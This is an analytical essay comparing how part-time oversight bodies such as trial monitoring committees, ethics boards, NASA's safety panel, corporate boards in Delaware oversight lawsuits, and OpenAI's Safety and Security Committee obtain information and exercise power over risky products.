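A clinical trial usually compares a new treatment with an older one or a placebo, and patients are assigned to each group at random. In most large trials, the patients, their doctors and the company's managers do not know who is in which group until the end, because knowing could affect how they treat people or report symptoms. Someone still has to check during the trial whether the treatment is killing patients.

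During a clinical trial, a data monitoring committee reviews the interim results. A statistician independent of the team running the trial holds the code that shows which treatment each participant received, and prepares tables of deaths, side effects and benefits for each group. Company staff may attend an open session about recruitment and data quality, but they leave before the committee discusses the interim results.

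This arrangement reverses the problem in the formal models, where managers know more than the board. The reviewers know how the product is performing and the managers don't, so managers cannot leave an awkward result out of the briefing. Every member also gets the same tables, which makes it less likely that only one person knows an important fact, as in a hidden profile.

A committee that checks a trial's results repeatedly before the trial ends is more likely to raise a false alarm. Suppose a drug has no effect, and the committee treats a difference between the groups as real if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. If it looks once, it has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If it looks five times as the results accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14%.

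Researchers therefore choose stopping rules before the trial starts, which means nobody can change them unnoticed after seeing which way the results lean. One common rule, the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, requires very strong evidence to stop early and less later on. With five equally spaced analyses, the first must show a difference so large that chance alone would produce it only about five times in a million. That threshold rises to just under 1% at the third analysis and about 4% at the last, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. Committees treat these boundaries as guides, and often require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit.

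The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows that a part-time monitoring board can get a harmful treatment stopped. In the 1980s American doctors gave drugs to heart attack survivors with irregular heartbeats, on the reasonable theory that suppressing the irregular beats would prevent sudden death. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a government agency, paid for the trial to test this theory. In April 1989 the trial's monitoring board recommended stopping two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because more patients were dying on them than on the placebo, and the investigators did so. In the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo (3.5%).

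An individual doctor could hardly have noticed this, because people who have had heart attacks often die of heart disease, and each death would have looked like a result of the illness. The board could see it because it had a comparison group and a simple outcome to count.

The committee only advises, and the sponsor has the formal authority to carry on. Sponsors usually accept a recommendation to stop, because a company that kept giving patients a drug after its own outside experts had found it harmful would have to justify this to regulators, ethics boards and courts. Nobody can say exactly how often sponsors refuse, because the committees' reports and minutes are normally confidential. The evidence that the committees work therefore comes mostly from individual cases, and people remember trials that stopped dramatically more easily than trials that should have stopped and didn't.

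Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, is a case of the second kind, at least with hindsight. In a trial that began in 1999, the committee saw more heart problems among patients taking Vioxx than among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. It let the trial finish; the numbers were small, and naproxen might have been protecting patients' hearts. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after the safety board of another trial, which used a placebo, recommended stopping. The first committee had good access to the data but could not tell from it which explanation was right.

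A similar dispute arose over aducanumab a year before the FDA's advisers reviewed it. Biogen followed a stopping rule set in advance and ended both trials in March 2019, because an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. The analysis combined results from the two trials and wrongly assumed that the drug worked about equally well in both. Additional data, collected up to the announcement, later showed one trial succeeding and the other failing. If the trials had run to the end, the FDA's advisers might have had a clearer answer.

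Stopping a trial early because of good results also has a drawback. Such trials tend to exaggerate the benefit, because chance results in the treatment's favor help trigger the stop. Bassler and colleagues (2010) compared 91 trials stopped early for benefit with 424 similar trials that were not, and found that the relative risks in the first group were on average 0.71 times those in the second. If the full-length trials found that a treatment cut deaths by 20%, the trials stopped early would typically have reported a cut of about 43%.

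A monitoring committee also has little control over what a company tells the public. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine was 79% effective in an American trial. The monitoring board had seen more recent data with a lower figure, and told both the company and the government institute helping to fund the trial. The institute published the board's concern within a day, and two days later AstraZeneca gave a revised figure of 76%. The difference was small, but the company corrected the figure quickly because the board could report to an institute that had the standing to speak publicly. A board that reported only to AstraZeneca would have had to persuade the company to make the correction.

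### A fictitious device and three ethics boards

Research ethics boards have the strongest formal power of the four bodies because they can refuse to let a study start. In the United States, many boards belong to universities or hospitals, and others are independent companies that review studies for a fee. A researcher who dislikes one board's decision may be able to go to another.

In 2008 and 2009 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested the independent boards with a fictitious device to help women heal after surgery (Kutz, 2009, *Human Subjects Research*). Investigators gave the device false specifications and made up a company and a researcher with a forged medical licence. The device matched several of the FDA's examples of products that pose a significant risk. The investigators sent a study plan for the device to three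 boards, chosen because they seemed to require less initial paperwork than others.

One board approved it unanimously after minor edits and described the device in its minutes as "probably very safe". The investigators had falsely claimed that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale. The board did not check the FDA's online database, which had no record of a clearance.

Another board noticed that the plan mentioned animal tests and asked for the results, which did not exist. One of that board's employees later called the proposal "junk". The remaining board asked for the diagram on which the surgeon would record his incisions, and voted unanimously to reject the plan. One member said it was the riskiest thing they had seen at that board. The investigators gave up on both boards because they could not answer the questions.

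All three boards had the same formal authority and received much the same documents. Two stopped the device by asking for evidence, while the third approved it after accepting a claim that it could have checked. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, identified the third board as Coast IRB, a Colorado company. Coast said it had thought its members' professional credentials protected its system well. It closed later that year.

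A sample of three boards picked for light paperwork can't be used to estimate how often ethics boards fail, but it does show why it matters that researchers can choose their board. If every board had a one-in-three chance of approving a bad study, independently of the others, a company willing to try three boards would have about a 70% chance of getting at least one approval.

The investigators also set up a fake ethics board that had a mailbox instead of an office and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real medical research company asked it to approve a new site for a trial involving invasive surgery. The federal health department listed the fake board in its register and accepted it as the reviewer for the fake device company. PharmaTimes' *IRB system flaws exposed at US Congressional hearing* reports that three employees handled about 300 registrations and 300 such applications each month,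 or about ten per employee each working day. Officials said they did not check whether the information was true.

Review boards have also been short of time. GAO's *Protecting Human Research Subjects* warned in 1996 that pressure on time and resources was weakening local review, and found that some boards spent only a minute or two on each study. That is too little time to search a database or read the results of animal tests.

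It is harder to establish whether ethics boards protect people in general. Abbott and Grady (2011) reviewed 43 empirical studies of American boards. The studies described how boards were organised, how long reviews took, and how differently boards could treat the same proposal, but gave very little evidence on whether the boards made participants safer. In 2023 the GAO was still recommending that the health department look for ways to measure how effective the boards were. The obvious test would be to compare reviewed studies with similar unreviewed ones, but few people would think it ethical to run studies without review.

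### Advice without a key

Congress created NASA's safety panel after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts during a ground test in January 1967. Its job was to review safety studies and operating plans and advise the agency on hazards, but it could not stop a launch. Its support staff were generally full-time NASA employees.

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had damaged the wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) attributed the accident to NASA's organisation and culture as much as to the foam. Foam had been striking shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem.

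In 1996, as NASA was handing much of the shuttle's daily operation to a single contractor, the panel reviewed the change and concluded that it had not "inadvertently created unacceptable flight or ground risks". The investigators later wrote that this favourable assessment proved temporary. In 1999, after several close calls, another team found that the shuttle programme was using past success to justify more risk and that its safety staff were not independent enough.

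The panel may have been right at the time. NASA was just beginning to carry out the contract, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board accepted that the contract's effects did not appear immediately. Over time, experienced engineers changed jobs, the number of inspections fell, and NASA came to rely on the contractor to find its own problems. A favourable review can become outdated when the organisation changes, even if no one made an obvious mistake.

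In April 2002 Richard Blomberg, who had recently chaired the panel, told Congress that he had never been as worried about the shuttle's safety as he was then. He was mainly concerned about ageing equipment and postponed upgrades, but no one was required to act on his warning. All nine members resigned in September 2003, a month after the accident report, and NASA appointed a new panel.

Giving the safety panel more power might not have saved Columbia. The shuttle was in orbit for about two weeks after the foam struck it, and engineers who wanted photographs of the damage could not persuade programme managers to request them. A panel that meets a few times a year is badly placed to settle such a dispute. The engineers needed someone senior who was there every day and did not answer to the managers in charge of the schedule.

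A task force had suggested something like this in 2002. An independent safety office, NASA and the contractor would each hold one of three "keys" to each launch, and no shuttle would fly without all three. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought the plan imperfect but agreed that an independent body should have authority to halt preparations or step in during a flight.

The investigators' preferred models were full-time organisations. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit company with about 2,200 technical staff, follows US Air Force launches from the design requirements to the post-flight review, and writes a formal letter stating that each vehicle is ready. The investigators reported a failure rate of 2.9% for those launches and 14.6% for commercial ones. Differences in rockets, budgets and payloads could explain much of that gap, so the figures are only suggestive. The US Navy's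 reactor programme also gives control of technical requirements to people who are not responsible for cost or schedule. Its leaders ask for minority opinions, and if nobody offers one, managers have to do the critical examination themselves.

### What carries over to company boards

The bodies with real influence differ most clearly from the others in where their reviewers get their facts. Formal power does not explain their influence, since an ethics board with a veto approved an imaginary device and monitoring committees with no veto have ended large trials. Monitoring committees get their facts from a statistician outside the company, FDA advisers hear from government reviewers as well as the manufacturer, and the two ethics boards that stopped the device demanded documents. NASA's panel depended heavily on the agency it was reviewing. The outside assessors that some AI developers use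 could do part of the statistician's job for a release panel, if their results reached the reviewers directly.

Influence also seems to depend on how easily someone can bypass the reviewers. A company can try another ethics board, and the FDA can leave a drug off an advisory committee's agenda, but a sponsor cannot easily replace a monitoring committee mid-trial because it dislikes what the committee might find. It also matters whether others can take up the reviewers' objections. The FDA approved aducanumab despite its reviewers' vote against it, but others could use the arguments they had made in public. AstraZeneca's monitoring board could take its concerns to a government institute.

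These patterns come from four bodies that differ in many other ways, so they can't show how much any one feature contributes. They do fit the evidence from companies and laboratories.

Corporate boards cannot simply copy these arrangements. A regulator that can forbid the sale of a drug backs the FDA's committees and, in many trials, the monitoring committees. A company that overrules its advisers still has to satisfy that regulator. If no such agency backs a company's release panel, management may make the final decision to release the product.

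Public meetings would be difficult as well. A drug company can discuss its results openly because it usually has a patent, and data on side effects such as strokes does not help anyone cause them. A technology company might have to reveal a security flaw or explain how to misuse its product. It could publish the board's vote and reasons with the dangerous details removed, but outsiders would have to trust whoever removed them.

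Medical reviewers also answer narrower questions than directors do. An FDA committee considers one drug for one group of patients, and a monitoring committee asks whether one group in a trial is doing worse than another. Directors who approve a general-purpose product have to think about uses that nobody has tried yet. They can narrow the question by considering a specific release, with limits on who may use it and how.

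Measuring harm is probably the hardest part of a trial board's work to transfer to weapons or AI. The heart trial's board could compare deaths in two randomly assigned groups, and had agreed beforehand roughly what difference would matter. A panel reviewing a new weapon or AI model has no placebo group, may not know what kind of accident to count, and has to decide before anyone outside the developer has used it. Setting a threshold in advance still prevents managers from changing it after an unwelcome test result, but somebody first has to show that the test predicts harm.

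## What court cases show about boards that missed product dangers

When a dangerous product costs a company a lot of money, its shareholders sometimes sue the directors. The shareholders' lawyers may obtain minutes, slides and emails that companies normally keep private. Judges in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, have described such records at length in cases about ice cream, a cancer drug and an airliner.

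In all three cases, the directors asked for dismissal before trial. At that stage, a judge takes the shareholders' specific factual claims as true and decides only whether the suit may continue. No court in these opinions found that a director had broken the law.

### The duty of oversight

Under Delaware law, directors must try in good faith to set up a system that reports serious risks to them and to heed its warnings. Lawyers call this the duty of oversight, or the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case about a healthcare company whose staff had allegedly paid doctors for referrals. Directors can breach it by making no real attempt to set up a reporting system, or by consciously ignoring the warnings from one they have.

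Either way, the shareholders must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Gross carelessness is not enough because, as Slights (2019) explains in *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation*, directors who had to pay for every wrong decision could not take the risks that earn a return. A director who skims a safety report the night before a meeting and misses the point has probably not breached the duty. The duty therefore does little about lack of time, one of the main weaknesses of part-time review.

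Most of these suits fail before trial. The loss belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether the company should sue. Shareholders can take over the claim if they show that the board cannot judge it fairly, usually because most of the directors could themselves be liable. They must show this with specific facts about what the directors knew, before they can question witnesses. Judges will not infer from a disaster alone that the board ignored warnings. William Allen, the judge in the Caremark case, called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a shareholder to win with.

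Slights explains that Delaware courts are more willing to hold directors liable for failing to monitor compliance with the law than for failing to foresee a business risk. Shareholders may therefore find it harder to sue a board that ignored the dangers of a new technology if legislators have not yet written safety rules for it.

Only the company's losses count in a shareholder derivative suit. Zurn (2021), in *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, acknowledged that the people who died in the 737 MAX crashes and their families were the primary victims, but the case was about the billions of dollars that Boeing and its investors lost. If a product badly hurts strangers but costs its maker little, shareholders have almost nothing to recover. Other enforcers, such as the state attorneys general with authority over OpenAI, may care about the public's losses.

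### Listeria at Blue Bell

Blue Bell Creameries is one of the largest ice cream makers in the United States. In early 2015 its products caused an outbreak of listeria, a bacterial infection, that killed three people. According to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*, the company recalled everything it sold, stopped production at all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workers. It survived on emergency financing that greatly reduced the existing owners' stakes.

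One of those owners, Jack Marchand, sued the directors. VanHofwegen describes Marchand's allegations in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a case summary for law students. Managers had received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak, but the board's minutes for that year mentioned none of them. The directors had heard some good news about food safety. According to the minutes, they first discussed listeria in late February 2015, after a recall had begun, and left the response to management.

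Blue Bell's board had no committee for food safety, no regular date for discussing it, and no rule that managers must report on it. The directors argued that the company had met regulators' requirements and that managers had briefed the board on operations. A lower court accepted this and dismissed the suit, but the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously reversed the dismissal in June 2019. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019) held that directors must at least try to set up a system for the board itself to monitor a risk as central to the business as food safety was to Blue Bell. Passing inspections did not show that the directors had tried. The suit reportedly settled in 2020 for $60 million.

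The legal standard for board oversight is low. If Blue Bell's directors had put food safety on the agenda every three months and heard a reassuring report each time, Marchand would have had a much weaker case, although the same customers might have died. The ruling is more useful for its account of how information failed to reach the board. Nobody was required to tell the directors about the ten reports, so they could remain uninformed without anyone deceiving them.

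Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) stressed that the facts were unusual and that these suits remained very hard to win. But less than four months after the Supreme Court reversed his decision to dismiss the case, Judge Slights relied on its ruling when he let the suit against Clovis's directors continue.

### Unconfirmed results at Clovis

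Clovis Oncology was a small drug company with no products on the market. Its best hope was rociletinib, a lung cancer drug competing with AstraZeneca's Tagrisso. The most important figure in the clinical trial was the response rate, the percentage of patients whose tumours shrank by a meaningful amount. A tumour can look smaller on one scan and not on the next. The shareholders said the trial's rules therefore allowed Clovis to count only responses that a further scan had confirmed.

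They alleged that Clovis was mixing confirmed and unconfirmed responses, and that the board's own papers showed it:

| Date | What the board saw | What the company told outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | 58%, which managers expected to improve after patients' second and third scans | 58%, in an August press release |
| Autumn 2014 | 63%, beside a confirmed 70% for Tagrisso, and a slide marking the rate as unconfirmed | A rate similar to Tagrisso's, then 67% in November |
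| December 2014 | A forecast of less than 60% by mid-March, and possibly less than 50% | The earlier figures again, in an annual report that the directors signed in February |
| April 2015 | At most 53.3% in any group of patients, and as low as 37.1% | 59%, in a medical journal the next day |
| October 2015 | 46%, with a label showing that it included unconfirmed responses | 60%, in a November press release |

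Managers also told the board in 2014 that only 80% of unconfirmed responses were later confirmed. A director could have estimated from this that a reported rate of 60%, if it came entirely from first scans, meant a confirmed rate of about 48%.

In July 2015 managers received final trial data showing a rate of 42%. A week later Clovis raised more than $316 million by selling shares. Every director signed the prospectus, which gave the rate as 60%. Slights does not say that the outside directors had seen the 42% by then, but the slides from April were reason enough to question the 60%. In November the company announced that the confirmed rate might be as low as 28% to 34%. Its share price immediately fell by 70%, wiping out more than $1 billion.

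Unlike Blue Bell's board, this one had a reporting system. One of its committees was responsible for compliance with FDA rules, and the directors spent hours discussing the trial. Slights doubted that anyone could prove the board had no such system. He let the suit proceed on the other claim, that the directors had consciously ignored the warnings they received.

They were also well qualified. One was a Harvard medical professor who had led early trials of cancer drugs, and several others had run or invested in healthcare companies. That made it harder to argue that they had not understood a label on a slide. The directors and the finance chief together owned about 17% of the company, so they lost a lot of their own money when the share price collapsed. Three directors had sold some shares before then, but they kept at least 96% of their holdings, and Slights dismissed the insider trading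 claim. The board's expertise and financial stake did not lead it to challenge a number that everyone wanted to be true.

The directors said in their defence that the FDA had put the drug on a fast track that allowed unconfirmed interim results, and that its guidance was less clear than the shareholders claimed. Slights could not settle this without a trial. He also warned that the shareholders would find it hard to prove that poor oversight had caused the loss, because the drug may not have worked. Better questions from the board would not have made the drug work, though they might have stopped investors from overpaying for the shares.

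### Boeing's 737 MAX

Boeing's board approved the 737 MAX in August 2011, when Airbus was selling a more fuel-efficient rival. Fitting larger engines to the existing 737 would take about six years, while a new aircraft could take ten. The directors asked about engine options, staff, possible delays and customers' contracts, but according to three people at the meeting, none asked what the larger engines would mean for safety. The board then authorized the chief executive to settle the final design and to build and deliver the aircraft without returning to the board.

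This was the closest the board came to a release decision, almost six years before the first delivery. MCAS, the software that later caused the crashes, did not exist yet. Engineers added it to push the aircraft's nose down, because the new engines tended to tilt it up. MCAS relied on a single sensor, of a kind that ice, lightning or a bird could disrupt.

In 2013 engineers proposed a way to detect false readings. Managers rejected it because of the cost and the extra pilot training. Flight tests in 2016 led Boeing to change MCAS so that it could also act at low speeds. Boeing concluded that a malfunction could be catastrophic if the pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, but assumed that pilots would respond within four. That November, Boeing's chief technical pilot told a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to regulators about the software. In the summer of 2018 a senior manager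 at the MAX factory wrote that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing aircraft.

Zurn found no evidence that any of these warnings reached the directors. None of the board's five committees was responsible for aircraft safety. The company's main internal channel for safety concerns went no higher than middle managers.

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that unless Boeing changed the software, the existing fleet would have a fatal crash every two or three years. Boeing reached the same conclusion in its own assessment.

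Dennis Muilenburg, then chief executive, first wrote to the board about the crash a week later. His half-page email expressed confidence in the fleet and did not mention MCAS. On 12 November the Wall Street Journal reported that Boeing had withheld information about the software from pilots and airlines. One director forwarded Muilenburg a news summary, saying he was sure Muilenburg would brief the board. Muilenburg did so the same day and called the report "categorically false".

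The directors first spoke as a group on 23 November, in a call that Muilenburg had described as optional and for which nobody kept minutes. His talking points explained MCAS and a planned software update, so if he followed them, the directors who joined learned about both. The points also included complaints about the press coverage. At the two-day meeting in December, the agenda allotted five minutes to eight business items, including delays in delivering the MAX, and another five to a legal memo that covered the crash. In February the directors decided to delay any investigation of their own until the regulators had finished or the board thought one appropriate.

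On 10 March 2019 another MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. The pilots had followed Boeing's emergency procedures.

Zurn let the shareholders proceed on both grounds. On the facts they alleged, the board had no system for monitoring aircraft safety and then ignored the warning of the Lion Air crash. The formal models suggest giving the board a source of information other than management, and the weeks between the crashes are a useful test of that remedy. The directors could read about MCAS in the newspapers, but this didn't help much because they accepted the chief executive's denials without checking them.

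Five days after the Ethiopian crash, Arthur Collins, a Boeing director, suggested by email that the board devote an entire meeting to quality. At Medtronic, a medical device maker, he had begun every board meeting with product safety before turning to money. David Calhoun, Boeing's lead director, had also served on Medtronic's board. Zurn treated the directors' messages as evidence that they knew what they should have been doing. An email written after both crashes is weak evidence of what Collins thought before them, although his experience at Medtronic did come earlier. Calhoun's newspaper interviews were more damaging. According to the shareholders, he falsely said that the board had met very quickly after the first crash and had considered grounding the fleet.

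Once the directors took up safety, they made changes within weeks. In April, after 346 people had died, they set up a committee on aircraft design and production, and they spent two and a quarter hours of their next meeting on the MAX. The committee then held eighteen fact-finding sessions, but at more than half of them only one director was present, so a single part-time member did most of the detailed inquiry.

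### Who paid

Boeing's directors settled the shareholders' lawsuit in November 2021 for $237.5 million. Lieff Cabraser, one of the shareholders' law firms, called it the largest cash settlement of an oversight claim in a Delaware court. The money, minus the lawyers' fees, went to Boeing because the shareholders had sued on the company's behalf. The directors paid none of it. The D&O Diary's *Boeing Air Crash Derivative Lawsuit Settles for $237.5 Million* (2021) quotes the agreement, which required only the insurers to pay.

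A judge approved the settlement in February 2022. The crashes had cost Boeing about $22.5 billion, according to *Chancery OKs Record $237.5M Boeing 737 Max Damage Deal* (Montgomery, 2022), so the insurers covered roughly 1% of the loss. Boeing also agreed to appoint a director with aviation or safety experience and to create an ombudsperson role to handle employees' safety concerns. The ombudsperson reports to the company's chief safety officer, so serious complaints still depend on management to reach the board.

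Muilenburg left with share awards worth about $38.6 million. The shareholders also objected to this, but Zurn dismissed that part of the suit because the directors could reasonably have wanted to spare the company a public fight with him.

The sums usually quoted for Clovis come from other proceedings. BLB&G's *Medina v. Clovis Oncology* reports that investors who said the company had misled them settled a class action for $142 million. Clovis paid $25 million of that in cash and the rest in its own shares, so its remaining shareholders bore much of the cost. The US Securities and Exchange Commission obtained penalties of $20 million from Clovis, $250,000 from its chief executive and $100,000 from its former finance chief, who also gave up $454,154 in trading profits. It brought no claim against the outside directors in that action.

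Several protections keep outside directors from paying damages themselves. Delaware lets a company put an exculpation clause in its charter, which frees directors from paying damages for carelessness. The clause cannot cover bad faith or disloyalty, and the courts treat a breach of the duty of oversight as disloyalty. Shareholders bring oversight claims despite the poor odds because a negligence claim would usually get them nothing. If a court lets a suit proceed, the directors nearly always settle, and liability insurance, which the company normally buys for them, pays the settlement.

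Black, Cheffins and Klausner (2006), in *Outside Director Liability*, found 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of American public companies had paid damages or legal costs out of their own pockets. The best known followed the frauds at Enron, whose former directors paid $13 million, and the telecoms company WorldCom, whose former directors paid about $25 million. Directors were at real risk of paying mainly when the company was insolvent and the claims exceeded its insurance. Black and his co-authors concluded that the real threats to directors from a lawsuit are lost time, aggravation and damage to their reputations.

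Those consequences may still influence how directors behave, although they come years after the decision. Zurn's opinion names the Boeing directors and quotes their emails, which most directors would dislike.

### Getting hold of the records

The shareholders could describe what the boards knew because Delaware lets shareholders inspect company records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. Boeing's shareholders obtained more than 630,000 pages this way before filing their joint complaint, and Clovis's shareholders obtained about 3,000. K&L Gates' *Approval of US$237.5 Million Settlement in Boeing Derivative Action* (2022) says such requests supply the specific facts an oversight claim needs.

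In March 2025 Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records. Shareholders must now describe their purpose and the records they want in more detail, and they can normally see only formal documents, such as board minutes and the materials directors received in connection with actions they took. To get anything else, such as emails, a shareholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the particular record is essential. If a company has not kept minutes, a judge can order it to hand over the nearest equivalent.

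The change would probably have affected the three suits differently. Marchand relied on what Blue Bell's minutes left out, and shareholders can still get minutes. The Clovis case relied on slides, and a court might have to decide whether a slide shown to directors for information, on which they took no action, counts as material connected with an action. The change would have hurt the Boeing suit most, because the evidence of what directors knew came largely from emails, though shareholders might have obtained some of those because the minutes of the November call were missing.

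Shareholders may also find it harder to rely on Zurn's inference that evidence in the directors' favour did not exist if it was missing from so large a set of records. That inference is less convincing when the company hands over only the formal papers, since a director could plausibly say that he raised his concerns by phone or email. But a board that wants to prove it did its job now has even more reason to keep full minutes.

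### Would heavier liability help?

If directors almost never pay, one obvious remedy is to make them pay. The usual objection is that good candidates would then refuse to serve, which is easy to believe when losses are very large. Suppose a director faced a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of paying 1% of a loss the size of Boeing's. The payment would be $225 million, which would ruin almost anyone, and the expected cost would be $225,000 a year. Few careful people would accept that risk for a part-time job, and those who did might be reckless or have little to lose.

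This argument is strong against unlimited liability but weaker against a modest penalty. A director who had to repay two years' fees after ignoring a clear warning would notice the loss without being ruined, provided no insurer could cover it. The Chinese directors objected more often after regulators penalised a colleague, which suggests that fairly small sanctions can change how people vote.

Heavier liability could also produce defensive paperwork. After the Boeing ruling, the law firm Weil Gotshal reminded directors that overseeing product safety is important, then said that documenting this work might matter even more for litigation, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021). That is sensible legal advice, but a board can set up a safety committee, receive a quarterly report and record that "discussion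 followed" without learning anything that would change a decision. Directors may also avoid writing candid messages. The shareholders used Collins's email against the board, even though he was the director who asked for a proper review of quality.

Some of this paperwork would still be worth having. If a manager must report every positive listeria test to a committee, the directors can no longer say that nobody told them, and a manager who leaves one out has broken a rule. The Clovis papers show the limits of such a rule, since those directors had the reports and allegedly did not act on them.

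### Three cases that began with disasters

The shareholders' lawyers in effect wrote the accounts in these opinions, and they chose the most damaging documents to quote. A trial might have produced better explanations for some of those documents. But the accounts are more than accusations, because many of the details come from the companies' own records. Boeing's directors submitted 88 exhibits, and Zurn concluded that these supported the shareholders.

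Court cases leave out boards whose companies avoided disaster. Many companies without a board safety committee have presumably never had a fatal accident, and their board minutes stay private. Boeing's shareholders pointed out in their complaint that Southwest, Delta and four other airlines oversaw safety at board level. This shows that Boeing could have done the same, but not that the airlines' committees prevented any crashes. Airlines also face different risks from manufacturers.

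The legal test makes the selection bias worse. Suppose 1,000 companies sell dangerous products and half of them have a safety committee on the board. If the committees achieve nothing and 1% of each group suffers a disaster, there will be five disasters at companies with a committee and five at companies without one. If judges then dismiss the suits against boards that had a committee and let the others continue, every board in the surviving cases will lack one. A reader of those opinions would naturally but wrongly conclude that committees prevent disasters.

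## OpenAI's safety committee: powers, information and record

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a small group of part-time directors who can halt the release of an AI model. More is publicly known about it than about any similar committee at other AI developers, because two state attorneys general set conditions for it and its chair later described its work in court.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Since October 2025 it has had two main parts, a charity called the OpenAI Foundation and a company called OpenAI Group PBC, which builds and sells the models. The company is a public benefit corporation (PBC), which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Both parts share the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people) benefits all of humanity. The Foundation appoints the company's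 directors, and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a committee of the Foundation's board.

### The board before the committee

Until 2024 the nonprofit's full board oversaw safety. It had a great deal of formal authority, including the power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but its information was poorer. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who sat on the board, said in a 2024 podcast interview that nobody told the directors about ChatGPT before its release in November 2022, and that they learned of it from Twitter. Altman has said he strongly disagrees with her recollection of events.

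Managers and the board may have differed partly over what counted as a major release. ChatGPT used a kind of model that outside developers could already try, and OpenAI presented it as a research preview. Altman now calls it a "bumbling preview", according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Managers may have thought there was nothing for the board to decide. But a board that sees only what managers consider important will miss anything whose importance they underestimate, and few people at OpenAI expected ChatGPT to matter as much as it did.

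OpenAI also had an internal panel, the Deployment Safety Board, to examine models before release. Microsoft tried out a version of GPT-4 in India before the panel had evaluated it. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified about the panel in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing Altman and OpenAI of abandoning their charitable purpose. She said the model did not present a huge risk, but the company needed to set strong precedents as the technology grew more powerful, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

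On 17 November 2023 the board removed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, but gave the public few details. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman returned within five days. Most of the directors who had voted to remove him then left the board. A law firm hired to review the events concluded in March 2024 that a breakdown in trust had led to the removal, but that Altman's conduct had not required it.

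The jury in Musk's case heard from some of the people involved. Toner said in a recorded deposition that the nonprofit's mission was "deeply related" to safety, Courthouse News reported. A director who had voted to remove Altman suggested that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling that mission, according to Piedmont Exedra. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026). The verdict on Musk's claims does not settle how well the board had supervised safety.

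OpenAI's directors in 2023 had the power to dismiss Altman but could barely use it, because doing so nearly destroyed the organisation. One of the Israeli boards had a milder form of this problem, and approved a budget it disliked rather than risk losing its chief executive. Delaying a single model is a much smaller step that hardly anyone would resign over, so the SSC's narrower power may be more useful in practice than the right to dismiss Altman.

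### What the attorneys general secured

In September 2024 OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) an oversight committee of its board. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named four members: Zico Kolter, the chair, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

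A year later OpenAI wanted to restructure its business, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could have objected. They agreed not to in return for a list of commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains those that matter most for the SSC:

| Subject | What OpenAI committed to | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
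| Approval | A contract between the company and the Foundation gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security | The scope depends on how OpenAI reads "safety and security" |
| Halting a release | The SSC can require safeguards or halt a release, even where the risk thresholds would permit it | The committee has to know that something is wrong |
| The chair's access | The chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and receives whatever its directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get on safety | The other members do not get this right, and management still writes most of the papers |
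| Purpose | On safety and security, SSC members and company directors may consider only the mission | The mission is broad enough to support opposite decisions |
| Support | The company must lend the Foundation the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge | Borrowed staff still work for the company |
| Separate directors | Within a year, at least one director besides the chair must sit only on the Foundation's board | Everyone else may sit on both boards |

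Under the memorandum, the committee has the unusually strong power to halt a release that the thresholds would permit. AI developers normally test a model for particular dangers and compare the results with limits set in advance. The committee can act on a danger that nobody thought to test for, and managers cannot overcome its objection just by showing that the model passed.

It matters whether a release needs the SSC's approval or goes ahead unless the committee intervenes. If approval is required, a member who has not finished reading can delay the release by doing nothing. Otherwise, the release can go ahead while that member is still reading. The phrase "approval right" suggests that approval is required, but confirming this would take the contract, which OpenAI had not published by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring.

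The duty to consider only the mission is very different from ordinary company law. Shareholders who sue for breach of the duty of oversight can recover only what the company lost, so harm to outsiders hardly counts. SSC members are supposed to put the public first and ignore profits, so they should refuse a profitable product if its expected harm to the public outweighs its benefits, even if the company would never have to pay for the damage.

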